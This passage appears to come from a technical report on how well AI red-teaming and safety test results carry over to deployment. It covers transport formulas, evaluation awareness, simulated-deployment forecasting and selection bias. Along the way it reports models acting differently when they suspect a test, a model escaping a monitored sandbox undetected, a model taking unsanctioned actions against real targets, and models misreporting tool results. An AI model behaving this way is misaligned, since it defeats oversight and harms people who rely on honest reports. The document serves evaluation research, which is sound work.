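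The evidence from the laboratory is less clear. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, which suggests they missed some of the available help. But neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at cell culture, so practice may matter less when the hard part of a task is physical.

Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they will use a model some years after its release, once they have had time to learn. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second, but a trial on volunteers with four hours of training measures only the first.

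## Test settings and the effect of being tested

Even if a company's testers match its eligible users exactly, it can still get the wrong answer by testing the model in a setting no customer will use. For example, it might test a chatbot on its own and then sell it connected to customers' email and files. Applying the result from the first setting to the second is called transport, and it depends on knowing where the settings differ.

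### Marking where test and deployment differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, developed a graph called the selection diagram for this problem. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a safeguard against prompt injection, let X be whether the safeguard is on, Z whether the session has tools, and Y whether the attack succeeds. Arrows run from X to Y and from Z to Y.

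The developer then adds a square node, S, for each way test and deployment might differ, with an arrow to the variable it affects. If customers use tools more often than testers did, but attacks on a session with tools work the same way in both places, S points only to Z. If attacks might also work differently in deployment, another square points to Y.

Each arrow missing from a selection diagram is an assumption. A developer who leaves out an arrow from S to Y assumes that an attack on a session with tools is as likely to succeed in the test as in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A developer who warns in a safety report that real use may differ from the test has declared a threat, but to draw a selection diagram, the developer also has to show where the difference lies.

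When S points only to Z, the result can be transported. Write do(x) for setting the safeguard on or off, as opposed to customers choosing it, and mark deployment with an asterisk. Then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The derivation takes three steps:

1. P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x)), which splits sessions into those with and without tools.
2. P\*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z), because S affects Y only through Z.
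3. P\*(z | do(x)) = P\*(z), because the safeguard does not change whether a session has tools.

The developer gets the first factor of the formula from a randomised test and the second by counting sessions in deployment. With invented numbers:

| Sessions | Share of test | Share of deployment | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 80% | 30% | 4% | 1% |
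| With tools | 20% | 70% | 20% | 12% |

The safeguard cut attackers' success rate from 7.2% to 3.2% in the test. For deployment, the formula gives a fall from 15.2% to 8.7%, which is a larger drop in percentage points but leaves a much higher risk.

This is the same arithmetic as reweighting novices and experienced testers, and the diagram helps the developer decide whether it is appropriate. Suppose the developer had recorded account type instead of tool use, and business accounts were more common in deployment than in the test. Business customers use tools more often, but account type itself has no effect on attacks. If a promotion gave business accounts to people who never connect a tool, tool use hasn't changed and reweighting by account type would introduce an error. If more tool users signed up, the result does need adjusting. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so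 the developer has to know why the share of business accounts differs.

### A case with no formula

Suppose the developer tested the model only without tools. The formula requires the success rate in sessions with tools, but the test included no such sessions, so positivity fails. Tools also give attackers a new route, through instructions planted in emails and files, so the developer has to draw an arrow from S to Y.

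Deployment logs may not fill the gap. Suppose half the customers switch the safeguard on, mostly those who expect to be attacked, and attackers succeed against 10% of customers in each half. These logs fit at least two very different situations:

| Situation | Safeguard | Customers who switched it on | Customers who left it off | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works with tools | On | 10% | 3% | 6.5% |
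| It works with tools | Off | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| It does nothing with tools | On | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| It does nothing with tools | Off | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The developer sees only customers' results under the option they chose, and that figure is 10% in both situations. But the safeguard lowers the figure by 13.5 points in one situation and has no effect in the other. The test without tools can't show which situation the developer is in, because any result from it is compatible with both.

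Under Pearl and Bareinboim's general criterion, an effect can be transported if researchers can use the rules of do-calculus to rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a do(x). They can estimate those terms by observing deployment and the other terms from the experiment. Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that if no such rewriting exists, there is no formula for transporting the effect.

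The developer could avoid the problem by randomly assigning the safeguard among customers, but could then measure the effect from deployment data alone, without the earlier test. Before release, there are no deployment data. Felekis and colleagues propose a method for such cases that gives a range for the effect instead of a single value. In their benchmarks, the range contained the true effect when they allowed for a large enough difference between the two settings. A developer would still have to judge how large a difference tools might make.

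### When taking part changes the outcome

Every test differs from deployment, if only because it is a test. Medical researchers have a similar worry about trials. Dahabreh and colleagues discuss a trial of two types of obesity surgery in which participants attend regular clinic visits. Staff may advise them on diet and exercise, which could change their weight whichever operation they had. Some people who never join the trial might also exercise more just because they were invited.

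Researchers can rarely assign participation at random, but Dahabreh and colleagues cite a partial exception. In that study, researchers randomly assigned people to give informed consent or not, then gave everyone a placebo sleeping pill. Those who had not given consent reported a better effect on their sleep.

Randomising the treatment alone doesn't reveal a participation effect. Let Y(s, t) be the outcome with participation s and treatment t, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. A trial estimates

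E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

but doctors treating patients outside the trial need

E[Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

Everyone in the trial has s = 1, so the trial provides no information about outcomes when s = 0. If participation adds the same amount to both groups' outcomes, the difference between the groups is still right, although each group's average is wrong. But if participation changes how well the treatment works, the difference is wrong too.

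According to Dahabreh and colleagues, when taking part in a trial itself affects outcomes, a reweighted trial result can still be read as an estimate of what would happen if the whole target population got the treatment together with the trial's visits and advice. They contrast this with a study of letters encouraging employees to get vaccinated. Participation in that study probably had no effect of its own, because the letters didn't mention a trial and the researchers took the outcomes from routinely collected data.

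### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the AI counterpart of a participation effect. In a drug trial, that effect changes how patients behave but not the drug's chemistry. In an AI test, the language model under study processes the test materials, so it may recognise the test and change its answers even if the human tester behaves exactly like a customer.

Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models, when asked, could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use at well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show how often models make the distinction without being asked.

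More recent tests measure that directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested or changed its behaviour.

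Other tests give much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in under 5% of their reasoning, in every condition. The rate depends on the model and the test, so the 96% can't be applied to red-teaming campaigns in general.

A low or falling rate may also mean only that the model does not mention its suspicion. Donnelly and colleagues report that when AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

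Researchers can look for unstated test awareness in a model's internal activity. cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs of test awareness and linked them to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how much the model's behaviour changed or whether the changes made it look safer.

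Such readings may also be unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this recognition in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, none of which consistently did better than chance. They studied a different model from Anthropic's, but their result is a reason not to rely heavily on the 43%.

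Generalisation depends on how much a model's awareness of being tested differs between test and deployment. The original Qwen model suspected it was being evaluated in 14% of harmful requests from HarmBench and in 9.5% of real user conversations. A model that was equally suspicious in both settings could behave the same way in both.

### Why reweighting does not help

Reweighting changes how much each tester or prompt counts, but every result still comes from a model under test. In the earlier example of experienced testers and novices, reweighting to a population with 5% experienced users gave success rates of 22% without the safeguard and 6.75% with it. Suppose the model had been more careful because it detected signs of a test, and that in real use 90% of experienced users and 40% of novices would succeed without the safeguard, and 60% and 10% with it.

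| Estimate for all eligible users | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted test results | 22% | 6.75% | −15.25 points |
| Real use | 42.5% | 12.5% | −30 points |

The reweighted results have the right mix of users but understate both success rates and the safeguard's effect by about half. They describe what would happen if every eligible user attacked a model that responded as though the attack was probably a test. Replacing invented prompts with real ones would not correct the understatement if something else, such as a mock inbox, still showed that it was a test.

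In principle, the developer could use awareness as Z in the transport formula, calculating success rates separately for runs with and without suspicion and weighting them by how often the model is suspicious in deployment. But if the model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, a campaign of 200 runs has only about eight in which it doesn't. The model may have suspected a test in some of those eight without saying so, and they may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having less obviously harmful prompts.

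AISI's sandbox test illustrates how much results could depend on a model's awareness of being tested. The researchers asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest version without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. If half of those refusals came from suspicion, and the model would otherwise have tried with the same success, the undetected escape rate in real use would be about 31%. Nobody has reported what share of the refusals came from suspicion.

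### What would show that awareness changes behaviour

To find out whether awareness of a test makes models behave better, researchers need to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. A blatantly harmful request may both raise suspicion and make a refusal more likely, so models could behave better in the runs where they mention a test even if the suspicion has no influence on the refusal.

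*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. For almost all the models tested this way, the sentence increased stated awareness of being tested and reduced bias. This is good evidence that telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about a model that only guesses it is being tested, because the sentence also said that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior", which could work as an instruction to be careful. A stronger experiment would randomly add a sentence about a test, a sentence about real use or an irrelevant sentence.

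Another approach is to insert or remove statements about testing in the model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews such experiments, which have had mixed results. Knecht and colleagues found little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that one model, Kimi K2.5, refused more often on a safety benchmark when its reasoning said it was being tested. These experiments can miss effects that never appear in the reasoning. For example, training a model on documents about how evaluations work can make it score as safer even if it never says it is being tested.

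Abdelnabi and Salem instead altered the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that such an intervention is evidence of an effect only under the conditions tested. A developer therefore can't apply one model's correction factor to another.

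Developers also cannot assume that a model will always look safer when it thinks it is being tested. In a 2026 AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access and was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. A mistaken belief that everything was a test may have made its behaviour worse. But the model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the belief cannot be the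 whole explanation.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains this. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the newer models the same simulated task and randomly varying the cues about whether it is a test. If the improvement disappears when the cues point to real use, awareness probably explains much of it. If the improvement remains, training is the more likely explanation, provided that the cues reduced the models' awareness of being evaluated.

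## Test prompts, real traffic and forecasts checked after release

Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in every conversation longer than 20 messages and in no others, and its developer tests it on 520 single messages. The developer will see no failures, whether 30% or 90% of real conversations are long enough to trigger the misbehaviour.

Kaur (2026) proves in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that zero failures on test prompts put no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the two distributions of inputs. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts, P the distribution of inputs in real use, and h(x) the chance that the model fails on input x. Zero failures in n random draws from Q limit the average failure rate on test prompts, E_Q[h]. With 520 draws, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%. Suppose the model always fails on a set of inputs, A, and never fails elsewhere,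 and that A almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all real use. The test will almost certainly find no failures, yet the failure rate in real use, E_P[h], is close to 100%.

One possible link is an assumption that no kind of input is more than M times as common in real use as in the test. Then

E_P[h] = Σₓ P(x) h(x) ≤ M × Σₓ Q(x) h(x) = M × E_Q[h]

If M is 10, the limit on the real failure rate is 5.7%. For the chatbot above, no value of M is large enough, because the test contained no long conversations. The test fails the positivity condition, applied here to prompts instead of people. A developer who wants a limit has to find out how real use differs from the test, or test on real use.

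### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public lists of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The average similarities were 0.18 and 0.057 on a measure based on shared words, and 0.19 and 0.055 on one based on meaning.

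These figures describe the wording and topics of the prompts, not how often models fail on them. A model might fail equally often on two very different sets of prompts, and real queries are so varied that they may not resemble each other much either. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a benchmark result carries over to ordinary use.

The comparison has much less bearing on attacks. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, while real traffic also includes deliberate attacks and requests for help with misuse. AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

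### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried testing on real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that relies on the company's logs of people talking to its current model. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from the logs and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This part of the conversation is the prefix.
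2. They delete everything after the prefix and have the new model write the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader, which is another AI model with fixed instructions, counts how often each tracked kind occurs. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

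The linking assumption is now that people will send the new model conversations like those they sent the old one. This is far more plausible than assuming they will send it prompts like those in AdvBench.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. Their analysis of the three earlier models was retrospective, but they froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

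### Direction and size of the changes

Williams and colleagues compared the method with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These are real prompts too, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

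Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the four models produced any in response to these prompts, so the prompts showed no change at any release. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8 and rose to 4.6 over the next two releases. The lower rates are based on very few cases, but the real rate changed this much while the test kept showing zero failures, which is a practical example of Kaur's problem.

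The simulation did better than the difficult prompts only when the rate changed a lot. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change a lot, so the fairer comparison is probably across all 27 cases, where the simulation was right 74% of the time and the difficult prompts 59%.

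Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Many rates hardly change from one model to the next, so a forecast of no change could also have a small error. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested the forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

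The table gives some of the results, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation predicted a tripling in false reports about tools almost exactly, while a forecast using the previous rate would have missed the increase. It did badly on fabricated facts, whose rate had changed little. These two results nearly cancel in the average score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference, so the overall result depends heavily on these three behaviours. The simulation was closer than the previous rate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least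 1.5, and on three of the other nine.

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do sums but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, and implied that it would almost disappear when it actually tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the auditing step. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated responses would have revealed it before release. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

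### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts were therefore made before the team saw the results, but not entirely before deployment. The March forecasts did not reliably beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

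After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the forecasts they were comparing with their own. Correcting the mistakes made both competing forecasts stronger. The p-value for the comparison with previous rates rose from 0.20 to 0.66, and the one for the comparison with difficult prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They say that nobody should treat the second result as confirmatory, even though it is below 0.05. They deserve credit for reporting the corrections, but the evidence that their method forecasts rates better than the alternatives is weak.

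The same grader scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison shows how well the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader misses some kind of harassment in both, a forecast can match the measured outcome perfectly and still be too low.

### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different conversations, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's logs, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues conversations from its own logs, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

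r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the prefix error, because only the source of the conversations differs. The second is the environment error, because only the way of running the model differs (apart from chance). The two errors can cancel out. If the old conversations double the rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect despite both errors.

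Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the environment's software and the real product's, and they have since corrected it.

Tools are a more lasting problem. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests. The researchers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so they have another AI model simulate what each tool would return. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers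 gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

To try to remove the environment error, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two simulations. It replays GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and reports the change between them. This works if the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which may not be true if GPT-5.6 Sol relies more on a tool that the environment reproduces badly.

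Comparing two simulations estimates the change between models better than it estimates the rate itself. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break the company's harassment policy. The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, although the July comparison found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the sixfold gap therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades conversations. Those changes also prevented the company from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts remain the main test of the method.

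### Conversations shaped by the old model

In a prefix of more than one message, the user wrote each later message in response to the old model's replies. A user who gave up after the old model refused a request might have asked for the next step if the new model had helped. The logs don't contain that follow-up, so the simulation can show that the new model helps with the first request but not what it does afterwards.

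The opposite can also happen, when the logs contain many reworded requests from people the old model refused. Users of a more helpful model wouldn't need to send these. Even first messages depend on the old model, because people stop asking for things they have learned it can't or won't do.

The prefix error in the GPT-5.4 study was modest, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models that OpenAI released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. They simulate only one response per prefix. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though this too may depend on how similar the models are.

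Traffic also changes while the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Part of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which would reduce drift but not the old model's influence on what users write.

### Fewer signs of a test

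Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, because the prompts contain few of the cues that reveal a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own conversations and say whether each came from an evaluation. According to OpenAI, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

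Unprompted suspicion was much rarer. References to an alignment evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of traditional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the reasoning in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so 0.76% is not an exact baseline, but the gap suggests that a newer model may detect something artificial in replayed tasks that were once real.

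Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. Suspicion that Astra did not voice could still have contributed to it.

### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave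 more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat predicts a behaviour less accurately the further that behaviour is from simple chat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as false claims of finished work, as for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error on deceptive and similar behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

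Within chat, however, old public conversations seem good enough for rough comparisons of models, including models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

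This agreement counts in favour of artificial tests, because prompts very unlike ordinary traffic produced almost the same ranking. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect how careful and competent each model is in general, so the agreement doesn't show that WildChat measures high-stakes behaviour. Models could also rank similarly on both sets of prompts but fail at different rates on each.

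### Ordinary users and determined attackers

The conversations in the main study came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, employees, Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the API, which developers use to build their own products. The excluded traffic involves different settings as well as different people. Because the researchers excluded it from both the forecasts and the outcomes, the check after release could not reveal any error caused by leaving it out.

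For the ChatGPT users it covers, the simulation is useful evidence about whether a fairly common kind of misbehaviour is about to become much more or less frequent. It does not require anyone to guess what users will ask, and the difficult prompts were clearly worse at predicting these changes. The simulation is weaker evidence about exact rates, and a low forecast for a single behaviour does not prove that the problem has gone away.

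OpenAI's simulation could miss a large rise in attackers' success, partly because attackers are so rare. If one response in 100,000 goes to a determined attacker, and a new model raises that attacker's chance of success from 10% to 30% per response, the overall rate of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per 100,000 responses. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000, so the simulation would probably miss this threefold increase. Attackers may also be rarer in the sample than in real use, because people planning misuse have a reason to use temporary chats or refuse to share their data.

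A larger sample would not be enough, because the logs contain attacks on the old model. A new model might resist all of them and still fail against someone who studies its replies and adapts to them over dozens of messages. The simulation replaces only one response, so nobody in it reacts to what the new model wrote. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement. A red-teaming campaign can let skilled people adapt to the new model, but it can't show how many such people there will be after release or whether they will attack in the same way.

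## When the system's responses shape the sample

A tester who gets a refusal may reword the request, try another model or give up, while one who gets a promising answer usually continues. This freedom helps testers find weaknesses, but it also leads to outcome-dependent sampling, in which earlier responses affect what testers try, what they submit for judgement and what the organisers keep.

### From one response to the next

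Suppose a developer randomly assigns testers to a model with or without a safeguard. Each arrow in the diagram below runs from a cause to its effect.

```
safeguard → response 1 → next step → response 2 → submission → attack set
                ↑            ↑            ↑            ↑
              skill        skill        skill        skill
```

The next step is the tester's choice to continue with a new prompt, switch to another model or scenario, or stop. Skill stands for anything about testers that affects their results, and it is the same characteristic each time. The full diagram has one more arrow, directly from the safeguard to response 2.

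The safeguard, through response 1, and the tester's skill both influence the next step, which makes that step a collider, a variable with two causes. Random assignment makes the safeguard and skill unrelated among all testers, but they become related among those who continue, because someone who keeps going despite the safeguard's refusals is more likely to be an expert. The same happens among submitted attacks and among the attacks the organisers keep.

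### Comparing only the people who continue

An invented example shows how much this can distort a randomised comparison. Each group has 100 experts and 100 novices. On a second attempt, experts succeed half the time and novices 5% of the time, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard's only effect is to discourage people after their first attempt.

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
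| Experts who try again | 80 | 60 |
| Novices who try again | 60 | 10 |
| Expected successes on the second attempt | 43 | 30.5 |
| Success rate among those who try again | 31% | 44% |
| Success rate among all 200 testers | 21.5% | 15% |

The safeguard changes nobody's chance of success on a second attempt, but it leads most novices to quit. The success rate among testers who try again is therefore 13 percentage points higher with the safeguard, which makes it appear to help attackers. Dividing by all 200 testers gives the right direction for the safeguard's effect, because the developer fixed that number before anyone saw a response.

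*A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces biases in many kinds of medical study to this one pattern, in which researchers condition on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the treatment or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. Conditioning on the common effect can mean restricting the data, as in the table, or adjusting for it in a statistical model. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres say in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2018) that researchers often distort the results of experiments in this way without realising it.

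Coppock (2019) discusses a case that closely resembles judging only the attacks that testers submit. White and colleagues emailed US election officials a question about voting, using either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials replied to 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But the name had already affected who replied, so the two sets of replies may have come from different kinds of officials. Similarly, a safeguard that changes which attacks testers submit also changes what the success rate per submission measures.

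### When a full record is enough

Conditioning on a tester's next step does no harm if the organisers have recorded everything that affects both that step and the next result. Let H be the record up to some point, C = 1 mean that the tester continues, and Y be the result that the tester's next attempt would have. The condition is

P(Y = 1 | H, C = 1) = P(Y = 1 | H)

In the example, it holds once H includes skill. In both groups, experts who try again succeed 50% of the time and novices who try again succeed 5% of the time, so the false effect disappears.

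Course notes from UC Davis give a medical version. Patients who get a treatment may leave a study because of its side effects, and sicker patients may leave because of their symptoms. Among those who remain, the treatment can then look related to the outcome even if it doesn't affect it. But in this example illness affects dropout only through symptoms and test results that the researchers recorded, so comparing patients with the same records removes the bias.

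Automated red teaming can keep a nearly full record. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which one AI model writes tests, a target model responds and a third model judges the response. The program saves every result and uses them to choose what to test next. For each category of risk, it usually draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where f is the number of failures in n tests, then picks the category with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours categories that have produced failures but still sometimes picks little-tested ones. The choice depends only on the saved results and random draws, so unrecorded persistence or talent cannot influence it.

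People's choices depend on much more than a transcript contains. A tester may continue because of a private hunch, a message from a friend or an experiment on another company's model. If every novice stops after a refusal, the record also can't show how novices would do on the next attempt, which is another failure of positivity.

Even with a complete record, the organisers have to decide which effect to estimate. Comparing testers with the same skill and the same first response estimates what the safeguard does on the second attempt, but leaves out any effect it had by changing the first response. The intention-to-treat comparison is still the simplest way to estimate the safeguard's total effect on the testers.

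### Stopping at the first success

Stopping rules cause trouble even when nobody discards any data. Suppose a campaign has equal numbers of experts, who succeed on half of their attempts, and novices, who succeed on 5%. Everyone stops at their first success or after ten tries. A tester with success chance p then makes on average

(1 − (1 − p)^10) / p

attempts, which is about 2.0 for experts and 8.0 for novices.

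| Quantity | Experts | Novices | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Testers who succeed | 99.9% | 40% | 70% |
| Successes divided by attempts | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Average of testers' own success rates | 69% | 13% | 41% |

If all testers had made the same number of attempts, the pooled success rate would have been 27.5%, halfway between 50% and 5%. It was only 14% because novices, who rarely stopped early, made 80% of the attempts.

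Averaging the testers' individual success rates gives 41%, which errs in the other direction. An expert who succeeds on the first try stops with a 100% success rate and never makes the later attempts that would have lowered it.

Within each type of tester, however, total successes divided by total attempts gives the right answer. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, extend an old result called Wald's identity, which explains why. If the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far,

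expected successes = p × expected attempts

The identity holds for experts and novices separately, but not for a mixture of the two with a single p. A developer who recorded each tester's experience can therefore recover the 50% and the 5%, then weight them by the proportions of experts and novices in the eligible population.

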